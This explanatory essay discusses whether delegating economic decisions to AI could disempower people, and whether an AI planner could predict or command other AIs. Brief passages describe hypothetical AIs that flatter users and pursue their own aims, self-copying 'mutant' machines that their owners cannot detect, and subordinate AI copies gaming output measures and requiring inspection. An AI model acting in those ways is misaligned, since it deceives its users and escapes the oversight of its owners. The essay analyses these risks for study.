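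Owners of capital might lose influence too. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the feudal aristocracy at the time of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats could keep all their land and still lose influence as factories and railways created new fortunes. Owners in an AI economy would likewise have to hold the right assets. *Capital in the 22nd Century* adds that ordinary savers may not be able to buy them. When it appeared, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American with a workplace pension could not. Property also depends on governments that enforce it, and people who live entirely off shares would have no wages to fall back on if they lost them.

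*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a mathematical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that shows another way ownership could fail. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and they spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on owners being unable to tell reliably which machines aren't working for them. This supports Davidson's broader claim that people as a whole would lose control only if the AIs were misaligned, meaning that they didn't do what their owners intended.

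His rough personal guess is that AI is about ten times less likely to disempower everybody while doing what people intend than to cause either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment. He also sketches the strongest case he can for the opposite view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers and find it profitable to sell AIs that flatter people and sometimes pursue aims of their own. People adopt beliefs that excuse this and avoid AIs that warn them about it. The careful minority keeps its shares but controls less of the economy every year.

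Davidson also questions whether it is bad for people to lose these decisions. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares human control of an advanced economy to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If the AI really pursues the factory owner's goals, she may get more of what she wants by never interfering, but she still needs some way to check that it does.

### When AI does the shopping

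People may also hand over decisions as customers. An AI agent that compares prices and orders the groceries would save time and might find better bargains, but it would have to guess what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that its mistakes could also affect people who shop for themselves. In a large market, the agents' mistakes cancel out if they are random and independent. But if millions of agents favour the same online marketplace, or a seller learns how to manipulate them, demand for a product would reflect the agents' bias as well as what people want, and its price would be misleading. A factory owner who relied on that price would produce the wrong things, even if she made every decision herself.

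### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out politics. In both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, he finds that each setback makes the next one worse while nobody organises serious opposition. Real societies react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and voters who expect AI to take their jobs might restrict it before it does. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

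People may resist handing economic decisions to AI, so forecasts shouldn't treat delegation as inevitable. But a factory owner who refuses alone would be at a disadvantage if her rivals delegate, so resistance would usually require laws or agreements. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money on influencing politicians and public opinion. People are also more likely to organise against mass redundancies than against a change in how a factory orders tin, and AI may take over such decisions before it causes mass redundancies.

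Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, hope that people will build their own AIs instead of waiting for one to replace them. They think tacit knowledge can keep people relevant because AI companies find it hard to collect. A purchasing manager could train a personal agent on what she knows about her suppliers and share in what it earns, rather than letting the factory train one and dismiss her. Drago and Laine planned to develop such systems themselves. A personal agent might protect her income, but she would still lose the decisions, since Drago and Laine expect people to delegate more and more to these agents. The approach would also fail if her employer could record her work and train its own agent on it.

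### Laws, liability and the human touch

Some laws reserve decisions for people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. Licensing rules often require a qualified pilot, doctor or engineer. European Union law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them, such as refusing them a loan. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a computed credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

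The court was dealing with a general weakness in these laws. A firm can technically comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends. If she has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. She may also worry about getting the blame if she overrules the AI and is wrong, whereas nobody will blame her for agreeing with it.

Liability could discourage or encourage owners to delegate decisions to AI. An AI can't pay damages or go to prison, so somebody else has to answer for what it does and has a good reason to supervise it. But if the AI makes fewer expensive mistakes than the human manager, an owner worried about damages would have a reason to delegate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that legislators have yet to write many of the liability and insurance rules for AI.

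They also suggest that people may prefer a human judge, coach, poet or therapist. In such jobs customers are partly paying for a human, so the preference could survive even if an AI did the work better. But few people buying a can of soup care who ordered the tin, and a human therapist could keep her patients while leaving her prices, appointments and choice of office to an AI.

### Does comparative advantage protect decisions?

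Economists have a well-known reason to think that people will still have work when machines are better at everything. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them produces every good more efficiently, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Imagine an AI and a person who can each do two tasks:

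| | Contracts checked in an hour | Customer calls answered in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 2 | 5 |

The AI could check two contracts in the time it takes to answer one call. The person could check only 0.4 of a contract in the time she takes to answer a call, so she should answer calls while the AI checks contracts.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee her a decent wage. If the AI costs $1 an hour to run, it can answer a call for 2 cents, so nobody will pay her more than 10 cents an hour for the five calls she can answer. If chips and electricity were so scarce that the AI cost $500 an hour, she could earn up to $50 an hour. Her wage depends on how expensive it is to run more AI, and the number of AIs can grow very quickly, unlike the populations of the countries in Ricardo's example.

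Decisions get even less protection than jobs. Suppose a purchasing manager orders $10 million worth of tin a year, and an AI would save 1 per cent. That is $100,000 a year, so if the AI cost less than that to run, the factory would do better to use it even if she worked for nothing. She might keep her income by moving to a well-paid job answering calls, but she would no longer decide what the factory buys. If AI remained scarce, owners would use it first for the decisions with the most money at stake and leave people the ones that matter least.

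### A model in which people stop buying from AI

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion from Ricardo in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their model, people gain nothing from far more capable AIs and don't buy from them.

The model has a fixed amount of money, which passes between agents in rounds. An agent can be a person, an AI or a whole country. In each round, every agent spends all its money on its own products or other agents' products, in proportions that never change. Each dollar spent brings the buyer a fixed benefit that depends on the seller. Agents choose their proportions to maximize their average benefit per round over infinitely many rounds.

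Suppose there are only two agents, A and B. A spends a share *p* of its money on B's products, and B spends a share *q* of its money on A's. In the long run A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If a dollar brings A a benefit of *a* when A spends it on its own products and *b* when A spends it on B's, then A's average benefit per round is:

*q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose B spends all its money on A's products, and A gets a benefit of 1 from its own products and 1.5 from B's. If A buys only from B, each of them holds half the money on average, and A's benefit is 0.75 per round. If A buys nothing from B, A ends up with all the money, and its benefit is 1 per round. A therefore does better by refusing products that are 50 per cent better than its own. It gains from buying only if B's products are at least twice as good as its own. If B spends a quarter of its money on A's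 products, B's products have to be at least five times as good.

Cai and colleagues prove that the two agents will not trade unless each finds the other's products at least twice as good as its own. Even when trade would make both much better off, each may still refuse to buy because the other refuses. An agent never gets back the money it spends with someone who never buys from it.

The next example has two powerful AIs and two people. Every buyer, including each AI, gets more from a dollar spent on an AI's products than from one spent on a person's. An AI never buys from people, because it does better to buy from itself and keep the money. Any dollar that people spend on AI products therefore never returns to them. People who keep buying from AIs end up with no money and no benefit, so they do best to trade only with each other. On these assumptions, people would keep making their own economic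 decisions in a separate, poorer economy.

The conclusion follows mathematically from the assumptions, but several of them are hard to accept. The model assumes that a dollar always buys the same benefit, so prices never change. In a real market, people who were running out of money would lower their prices, and at some point an AI would have a reason to buy. The model also doesn't distinguish between goods. An AI can supply itself with everything, so it never needs a person's land or electricity, and comparative advantage plays no role. And because only the endless future counts, a cure for cancer that a person buys today adds nothing to her benefit if she later runs out of money.

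People in the model can also always live off what they produce themselves. If AIs had outbid them for farmland and energy, as in the extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could not return to a separate economy of their own.

Cai and colleagues plan to add distinct products, a growing supply of money, a preference for earlier benefits, and players who control several agents to the model. Letting players control several agents could change the result the most. If people own the AIs, the money the AIs' customers pay comes back to the owners as profit, so the owners have no reason to stop buying. A person who owns no part of any AI would still be in the position the model describes.

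## Can one AI model an economy run by other AIs?

If factory owners leave their purchasing to AI agents, forecasting the demand for tin requires forecasting what those agents will do. Alex Tabarrok thinks an AI planner would fail at this, because the technology that makes the planner smarter also makes everyone else's AIs smarter.

He first made the argument on the website Quora and repeated it in Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018). He allowed, for the sake of argument, that modern computers might be able to run a small economy from around the year 1800. But a modern economy contains many AIs, and he expected none of them to get far enough ahead to foresee what all the others would decide. He repeated the argument in Marginal Revolution in 2025 and predicted "an economy of von Neumanns", meaning millions of AI agents that buy, sell and plan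 their moves against one another. The phrase refers to John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory.

More computing power could make an economy more complex. Suppose a supermarket manager used to set the price of milk once a week, and an AI agent now resets it every hour after checking what rival shops charge. A planner who once had to predict one price a week would now have to predict 168, each of which depends on what other agents do.

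### Guessing what the others will guess

Robson and Tosi (2025) add in *AI and Political Economy* that each planning AI would have to model how the other AIs model one another. The can factory's agent orders tin according to what it expects the rival factory's agent to order, and the rival's agent does the same. To predict either order, the planner has to know what each agent thinks the other will do, what each thinks the other thinks, and so on. Robson and Tosi conclude that this is impossible.

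That conclusion is too strong. Suppose each factory orders 100 tonnes minus half of what it expects the other to order, because heavy buying by one raises the price of tin for both. An agent that expects its rival to order 100 tonnes orders 50. A rival that predicts this orders 75, and an agent that predicts the rival's 75 orders 62.5. The next two steps give 68.75 and about 65.6. The orders converge on 66⅔ tonnes, so the planner can stop after a few steps or solve for the final figure.

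The planner's task is harder if the agents react strongly. Suppose each factory orders 150 tonnes minus one and a half times what it expects the other to order. Starting from an expected order of 50 tonnes, successive steps of reasoning give 75, 37.5, 93.75 and about 9. If both agents expect 60, they both order 60, but from any other starting point the orders swing further from 60 with each step. The planner would then have to know exactly how many steps ahead each agent thinks. So the difficulty Robson and Tosi describe is real in some markets and slight in others, though mathematical proofs also show that certain kinds of mutual prediction are impossible.

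People also guess at one another's guesses, so a planner would face this problem even if nobody used AI. A reader of Marginal Revolution objected that, to a planner, a firm run by an AI is no different from one run by an inscrutable person, and that the AI might at least state its aims coherently. There is little evidence on whether it could. Hadfield and Koh point out that few researchers have studied whether AIs hold stable beliefs, how they revise them, or what they believe about others' beliefs. They also cite researchers who question whether language models have stable preferences.

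### How much computing power would the planner need?

Tabarrok gives no numbers, but a simple calculation of how much computing power a planner would need helps to test his argument. It is only an illustration, and neither he nor Robson and Tosi make it. Let *s* be the planner's share of all the computing power in the economy, so that the other agents hold 1 − *s*. Suppose that predicting those agents well enough takes a fraction *f* of the computing power they use themselves. The planner can keep up only if

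*s* ≥ *f* × (1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* ≥ *f*/(1 + *f*)

If *f* is 1, the planner has to do as much computing as all the other agents combined, so it needs half of all computing power. If a rough model is enough and *f* is 0.1, it needs about 9 per cent, and if *f* is 0.01, about 1 per cent.

Suppose every computer becomes ten times faster. The planner can compute ten times as much, but it also has ten times as much to predict, so *s* stays the same. Tabarrok is right that progress shared by everyone doesn't bring planning any closer. But it doesn't make planning harder either, unless it also raises *f*, so a planner with a large enough share would keep up however fast computers became.

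The calculation is too favourable to the planner in one respect, because it assumes that one prediction is enough. To choose between plans, the planner has to predict how the other agents would respond to each of them. If it compares 100 plans and each prediction takes a tenth of the computing power the agents use, the planner needs ten times as much computing power as the agents, or 91 per cent of the total. It would need less if it reused much of the work from one plan to the next.

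### Does the planner have to be far ahead?

Tabarrok doesn't explain why no AI will get far enough ahead. The lead a planner needs depends on whether it is compared with each agent or with all of them together. Suppose there are a million agents of equal power and *f* is 0.1. A planner with 9 per cent of the total power is 100,000 times as powerful as any single agent, although together the agents have ten times its power. So the planner can predict its rivals even if it is weaker than all of them combined, but it has to be far stronger than each one. Whether any AI could gain such a lead depends on chips, money and political power as much as on intelligence.

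Predicting a smarter agent doesn't always take more computing power. A driver who follows a navigation app usually takes the fastest route, which anyone with a map can work out, while a driver without one may take a wrong turn. A good purchasing agent buys from the cheapest reliable supplier, whereas a human manager might keep buying from an old friend. An agent can use a lot of computing power to find the best decision and still choose what a much smaller model would have guessed. Some agents may also try to be predictable, since a smelter that publishes its delivery dates and keeps to them is easier to do business with.

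Where being predictable costs money, however, agents have a reason to hide their intentions. An agent bidding for a crane wants to keep its maximum price secret. Another of Tabarrok's readers compared this to a society where nobody trusts anybody. People who hide their motives think about how others might detect them, and the others have to think about that in turn. He suggested that cryptography favours the side hiding something. Encrypting a message takes a fraction of a second, while breaking the encryption without the key can be beyond any existing computer. For agents with secrets, *f* could then be far greater than 1. Eventually, though, the agent has to place its order, and a planner that watches deliveries will see it.

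Computing power also can't replace facts the planner doesn't have. In a comment on Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a listener distinguishes two jobs that markets do: finding out what each person or firm would do in any given situation, and working out what happens when they all act at once. The listener thinks a superintelligent AI could do the second job well, and could find out what it takes to make a chair without asking a carpenter, but might never learn how much the carpenter would want to be paid to drive a taxi tonight.

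AI agents raise the same problem. The planner might be able to run an exact copy of the model that acts as the can factory's agent and buys its tin. But if the factory's owner has privately told the agent never to pay more than a certain price, the copy won't behave like the agent unless the planner knows the instruction.

### Would a rough model be good enough?

Tabarrok claimed only that no AI could "perfectly organize a modern economy", and several readers complained that this was an impossibly strict test, since markets aren't perfect either. One reader pointed out that he could guess what someone cleverer than him would like for lunch. He argued that a planner could likewise use simplified models of millions of AIs as capable as itself, as long as their choices tended to settle into a pattern.

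A second reader replied with an example. Suppose many workshops can make the same part from copper or silver, and the planner's model is too coarse to distinguish them. The planner therefore expects half the workshops to want each metal. But copper leaves a useful scrap behind, and every workshop's AI takes this into account, so they all ask for copper. When the planner rations it, they all switch to silver, and the planner has to start again. Errors like this don't cancel out, because thousands of good optimisers respond to the same small advantage.

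The planner can avoid this without knowing everything about every workshop. Parson mentions in passing that his AI planner, Max, could identify the parts of the economy where conditions change slowly or depend little on each other, and simplify its calculations there. It could then concentrate on places like the copper market, where a small error spreads.

The second reader also argued that a fair test would compare an AI planner with a market in which every firm has its own AI. Governments can already plan an economy badly without AI, he wrote, and whatever makes a planner better would improve a market too. The reader who had defended rough models agreed that this was a good objection.

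### A planner that gives orders

All these difficulties arise because the planner is trying to predict AIs that make their own decisions, which they wouldn't do in a fully planned economy. One of the first readers to comment, in 2018, said the other AIs would be subordinate to the planner and would have to obey it. Another thought that a centrally planned economy in which firms still make decisions was a contradiction.

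This is the best reply to Tabarrok. Walmart's head office doesn't have to guess how many tins of soup a shop will order, because head office places the order. A planner that commands the can factory's AI likewise doesn't have to predict the AI's strategy for buying tin. It needs to know how many cans the factory's machines can make from a tonne of tin. The copper problem also disappears, because the workshops no longer choose. The planner sends silver to half of them, and at worst some useful copper scrap is lost. In the calculation above, a planner that controls all the computers has *s* = 1 and has no independent agents left to predict.

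A planner that commanded the other AIs could also use their knowledge and computing power. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company of AIs that resembles "a unified intelligence" from the outside, in which millions of copies share everything they learn, including tacit knowledge. MacAskill likewise thinks a superintelligence could pass information around a large economy more easily if all the AIs were "working for the same boss", as Forethought's listener quotes him. The planner could leave some of the calculating to the other AIs. For example, it could tell the can factory's AI to make ten million cans and let it arrange the shifts and repairs. That would still be central planning as long as the factory couldn't sell its tin to somebody else.

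Tabarrok therefore assumes much of what he sets out to prove. He starts with a market economy, in which firms and people own AIs and use them for their own purposes. He gives a good reason to think no planner could predict such an economy in detail from outside, but little reason to think a planner would fail after taking it over. Robson and Tosi come close to admitting this by making an exception for a society in which nearly all citizens let their AIs synchronise with one another. They seem to doubt that citizens would agree to this, but a government might impose it without their consent.

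The argument is stronger against a planner with only partial control. Parson considers firms run by AIs that are separate from Max, have their own aims, and have internal workings Max can't fully see. Max would have to bargain with them on more equal terms than with human managers. A government that took over the economy one industry at a time would also face independent AIs until it had finished. If agents elsewhere foresaw that steel was next, they might buy as much as they could before the planner took control of it.

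### What the planner would still have to predict

A planner that controls factories still can't control what people want. Parson would let people keep choosing what they buy, partly so that the planner can learn what they like. But consumers may well have AI agents too, and then the planner would again face independent AIs. One of Tabarrok's readers gave the example of holidays in Tahiti. If everyone's agent calculates that it's better to wait and see whether places are left over, the planner will see almost no demand and may cancel the flights. The planner could ban such agents or allot holidays itself, but it would then learn less about what people want.

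Machines break down and snow blocks roads no matter who runs the economy, and Parson concedes that even a planner with unlimited computing power might have to use probabilities for such events. They are easier to predict in one way, because forecasting a snowstorm doesn't change its course. The planner can keep spare parts and revise the plan each morning.

A planner for anything less than the whole world would have foreign economies to predict, and those economies react to what it does. After a bad harvest in 1972, the Soviet Union quietly bought more than a quarter of that year's American wheat crop before the sellers realised how much it needed. Traders with AI and satellite pictures of Soviet fields would probably have raised their prices sooner. A planner that commanded every computer in a country with a fifth of the world's computing power, and had to predict the rest of the world,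 could keep up only if *f* were no more than 0.25.

Finally, subordinates may not do as they are told. For this reason, Parson rejected Quantity Max, which gives firms orders. He argues that no advance in computing would solve the problem while managers keep some discretion. Another of Tabarrok's readers recalled that Soviet citizens ran a large informal economy, supplied largely by theft from the official one.

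AI subordinates might be more obedient than human ones, especially if they were copies of the planner with the same aims. The planner could then simply ask them what they knew. But even identical copies can come into conflict once they have different jobs. If the planner judges a copy by one factory's output, that copy has the same reason to ask for extra steel as a Soviet manager had. Some of the work Hadfield and Koh cite also suggests that language models don't have stable preferences. If so, the planner can't count on its copies keeping the same aims.

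The planner would therefore have to check on its subordinates, which also takes computing power. If checking takes a tenth as much computing power as the work being checked, the planner would need about 9 per cent of its total for inspection, by the same formula as before. It could read a subordinate's records, test a copy of it in a simulated factory, and switch it off, which it could not do with a rival.

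## What has been proved about one system predicting another?

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology, the economist Hayek argued that anything that sorts objects into classes must be more complex than the objects it sorts. He concluded that a brain can never fully explain itself or another brain of the same kind. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), he thought only an "explanation of the principle" was possible for such complex things. If Hayek's argument also held for computers, no AI could fully model an equally complex one, and Tabarrok's doubts about an AI planner would follow from a general law.

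A simple version of Hayek's claim is easy to prove. Suppose an agent's memory can be in any of a thousand states. A planner with only 900 states can't record which one the agent is in, and a planner with exactly a thousand would need its whole memory to do it. So no planner can hold complete models of a million agents that are each as large as itself. But it doesn't need a complete model to forecast whether an agent will buy tin today, because it only has to distinguish two cases. Hayek didn't define complexity precisely enough to rule out such forecasts.

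### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated a different problem with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to escape Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him. The train stops at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get out at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees this, he will go to Canterbury too, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain of reasoning.

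In 1944 he and von Neumann published a solution. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes and took 50 from him if Holmes reached Dover safely and escaped abroad. If Holmes got out at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover, Moriarty scored zero. The solution is for Holmes to choose at random, getting out at Canterbury with a probability of 60 per cent. Moriarty then expects 40 points wherever he goes:

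Dover: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

Canterbury: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40

Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60 per cent, for similar reasons. Even if each man knows the other's probabilities, he cannot exploit them or predict which station the other will choose. But a planner might not need to predict each person's choice. If a thousand people in Holmes's position chose independently, the planner could expect about 600 of them to get out at Canterbury.

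### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose the planner forecasts whether an AI agent will buy tin today, and the agent reads the forecast and does the opposite. No forecast the agent reads can be right, even with better data or faster computers. This is a diagonal argument, a type of proof named after one by the mathematician Georg Cantor.

The argument assumes that the agent learns the forecast before acting and wants to contradict it. If the planner keeps the forecast secret, it could still be right every time. Most agents also have no reason to contradict a forecast. A can factory that needs tin, for example, will buy it whatever the planner expects. But a factory hiding spare steel from an inspector does have a reason, and if it learns which of its two warehouses the inspector will search, it will put the steel in the other one.

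Keeping the forecast secret may not be enough if the agent has a copy of the planner's program and data, because the agent could run the program, find out what the planner expects, and do the opposite. The planner would have to simulate an agent that was simulating the planner, and the calculation might never end. But the agent can find out the forecast this way only if it has enough computing power to run the program in time. If the planner had far more computing power than any agent, it could finish its forecast before any of them worked out what it was.

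### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that people's reactions to a forecast need not make it wrong. Herbert Simon proved a similar result about election polls in the same year. A forecaster can take the reactions into account in advance and publish a forecast that stays true after people react to it.

Suppose a planner publishes a forecast *p* of next month's tin price. A high forecast encourages mines to produce more and factories to use less, so it lowers the price. The price turns out to be 80 − 0.6*p*:

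| Published forecast | Resulting price |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68 |
| 40 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 32 |

Only a forecast of 50 comes true. To find it, the planner solves *p* = 80 − 0.6*p*, which gives 1.6*p* = 80.

A self-consistent forecast exists whenever reactions are continuous and bounded. Continuous means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the price jump. Bounded means that the price stays within some range, say 0 to 100, whatever the forecast. If the forecast is 0, the price can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the price can't be higher. The price must therefore equal the forecast somewhere from 0 to 100, because a continuous curve can't get from one side of a line to the other without crossing it. L. E. J. Brouwer proved a theorem in the early twentieth century that gives the same result for many prices at once.

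The agent that always does the opposite breaks the condition of continuity, because it jumps between buying and not buying. A large group of such agents can still be predictable. Suppose each workshop has its own limit, and uses copper unless the planner forecasts that the share of workshops using copper will exceed that limit. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a forecast of 30 per cent leads 70 per cent to choose copper, but a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. If every workshop has the same limit of 50 per cent, no forecast comes true, because a forecast of 50 per cent or less sends them all to copper and a higher forecast sends them all to silver. The planner in the earlier copper example had a similar problem, because all the workshops reacted alike. Differences between agents can therefore make an economy easier to forecast.

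The theorem shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to find it. To find it, the planner has to know how people will react to a forecast, and the calculation may be hard with millions of prices. There may also be more than one such forecast. For example, the planner could forecast that customers will empty a bank or that they won't, and either forecast may come true once published, so the planner's choice can affect whether the bank survives.

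### When a forecast changes the pattern

Past data can mislead the planner about how people will react. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in economic data can change when the government changes its policy, because people's expectations change. Suppose the records show that whenever the price of tin falls by 1, factories buy 10 tonnes more. The planner then starts cutting the price every December to clear its stocks. Factories notice, stop buying in November and wait for the cut, so the old rule no longer predicts what they buy. Similarly, if factories suspect the planner of publishing high forecasts just to lower the price, they will stop believing the forecasts, and the 0.6 in the formula will change.

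Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They proved that a developer can reach such a model by repeatedly using a model, collecting the new data, and retraining, as long as the measure of the model's errors is well-behaved and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model.

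When a forecaster minimises the squared error of a single price, the condition is that changing the forecast by 1 changes the price by less than 1. In the tin example, it changes the price by 0.6. A planner that publishes 60 sees a price of 44. It then publishes 44 and sees 53.6, then publishes 53.6 and sees 47.84. Each forecast is closer to 50 than the one before.

In the last section's example of strongly reacting factories, each one ordered 150 tonnes minus one and a half times what it expected the other to order. Suppose both base their expectations on the planner's forecast. If the planner keeps publishing the last outcome as its next forecast, its error grows by half each time. If it instead publishes the average of its last forecast and the last outcome, it approaches the right answer, 60 tonnes. After a first forecast of 50, each factory orders 75, so the planner publishes 62.5. Each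 then orders 56.25, and the planner publishes about 59.4. Simple retraining therefore fails when reactions are this strong, but a more cautious method can still work.

Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from the one with the smallest error once its effects on the data are counted. Neither is necessarily good for people. A forecast that shops will run out of flour may cause enough hoarding to guarantee that they do. A planner rewarded only for accuracy might choose this forecast over one that left the shelves full but sales hard to predict.

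### Two machines that predict each other

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) applies the diagonal argument to all devices that predict, observe or remember. Wolpert's model of a device has only two parts: a way of setting it up and a yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

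Wolpert proved that every device has something it can't infer. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. The proof makes no assumptions about physics or the speed of computers, and it holds even if someone has put the correct answer into the device's program.

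He then proved that no two devices can infer each other if each can be set up in any way, whatever the other's set-up. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose a planner and an agent can infer each other. Set up the planner to answer, "Will the agent say yes?" Its answer must then be the same as the agent's.
2. Set up the agent to answer, "Will the planner say no?" Its answer must then be the opposite of the planner's.
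3. The two answers must be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

At least one of the two must therefore be fallible, but it needn't be the planner. The theorem allows a planner to infer every agent, as long as no agent can infer the planner. Wolpert also considered a stronger ability, reproducing another device's answers however that device is set up. No two devices can have this ability over each other, so at most one device in a universe could have it over all the others.

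The theorem about mutual inference also doesn't apply if setting up the planner restricts how the agent can be set up. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) calls such devices not fully separate. The limit may therefore not apply to a planner that writes its subordinates' instructions. Wolpert thought the limits often didn't matter in practice, because people usually want answers only to particular questions. His proof concerns guaranteed answers to questions about the other device's answer. A planner that forecasts tin orders correctly 99 times out of 100 could do its job without answering such a question.

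### An endless price list

Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no list can include every number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone claims to have listed them all as endless decimals. One can then write a new number whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete. Mathematicians call a collection uncountable if no list, even an endless one, can include everything in it.

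In *Cantor's Diagonal Argument*, Murphy (2006) used this proof against Lange's Central Planning Board. He argued that the Board's trial-and-error pricing could match a market's innovation only if its price list included every good that anyone might invent. For example, since nobody could make a laptop in 1936, the Board would have needed to set the price of laptops so high that nobody wanted one. It would also have needed prices for trips to Mars and for every book that anyone might write. Murphy claimed that there are uncountably many possible goods, so the Board could not list their prices even with infinite time and paper.

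Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson, in *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?*, reply that possible goods are countable, because every good contains a finite number of atoms of a finite number of elements. Finite books are countable in the same way, since someone could list all possible one-letter books, then all two-letter books, and so on, and every book would eventually appear. Jablecki and Machaj (2008), in *Cantor's Diagonal Argument*, published in the same Austrian economics journal as Murphy's article, also reject his claim that goods are uncountable, and add that the number of prices doesn't matter to market socialism.

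Cottrell and colleagues also point out that only finitely many goods are in production at any time, and that a market couldn't search an infinite list either. A planner could add a price when somebody proposes a new product. Murphy anticipated this reply and objected that producers usually have to think of a new product before anyone asks for it, and that planners who choose which products to consider are no longer just adjusting prices automatically. This is a reasonable objection to Lange's scheme, but it doesn't depend on Cantor's mathematics. Cottrell and colleagues agree that the scheme doesn't provide for innovation, and suggest that more than one agency hand out a separate budget for experiments.

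In a related argument, *The Incompleteness of Central Planning* claims that the logician Kurt Gödel's theorems imply that no machine can replace the human mind, so a computer couldn't plan an economy even with all the right data. Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from them. The paper's argument needs the further assumption that people don't have a similar limit, which nobody has shown. A planner also doesn't have to settle every question in arithmetic to work out how much tin to order.

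### Learning from what rivals do

Agents might learn to predict each other by watching. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players of a repeated game eventually do so if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

That condition proved hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two smelters have agreed to keep their prices high. Each believes the other will keep to the agreement until some unknown month, or until its rival cheats, and then undercut for ever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain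 a grain of truth. But if each also thinks the other might copy its last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither had considered.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this difficulty is common. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and each thinks the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. In each round, each player calculates which choice is slightly better and plays it for certain. Neither is tossing a coin, so both have the wrong kind of model, and more observation won't correct it.

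Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games no learning method works. Their example is matching pennies. Each day Ann and Bea choose heads or tails. Bea buys Ann a treat if they match, and Ann buys Bea one if they don't. The treat depends on their choices, with an ice cream for two heads, for example, and a milkshake for two tails. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

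Suppose Bea thinks that Ann will choose heads with a probability of 12.7 per cent. If Bea is perfectly rational, she will choose at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her given that figure. If tastes vary continuously from person to person, the probability of such an exact tie is zero, so she will definitely play one side, say tails. If Ann predicts this, she will play tails too, but if Bea predicts that, she will play heads. There is no pair of definite choices that both women could predict and still want to make, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

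That version assumes they think only about today's treat. Foster and Young proved the result for players who also care about the future. It applies to a class of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, apart from small random differences in the payoffs, and in which equilibrium requires both players to choose at random. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. In an early version of the paper, these failures happened in almost every period, but the published *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that they happen "a positive fraction of the time".

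A planner who searches one of two warehouses for steel hidden by a factory is playing a similar game, and might never learn to predict the factory from its past choices. But the theorem applies only to players who are perfectly rational, don't know each other's payoffs, and observe only each other's actions. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who are almost rational, and who keep testing and replacing their theories about each other, can be close to equilibrium most of the time.

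The theorem is also about players who predict each other, while a planner may only be watching. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still see regular behaviour on average. In games like matching pennies, if each player responds to how often the other has chosen heads, those frequencies settle down, even if neither ever learns what the other will do next. Such averages could be enough for a planner that needs to know how much steel a thousand factories will use.

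### Reasoning about equals

Leike and colleagues showed that agents can consistently reason about others as powerful as themselves. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program will give a certain output. The program can itself consult the oracle, so it could be written to query its own output and then produce the opposite. In that case the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, and the program produces each output half the time. Neither answer is wrong, because neither output is more likely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution for Holmes was much like this.

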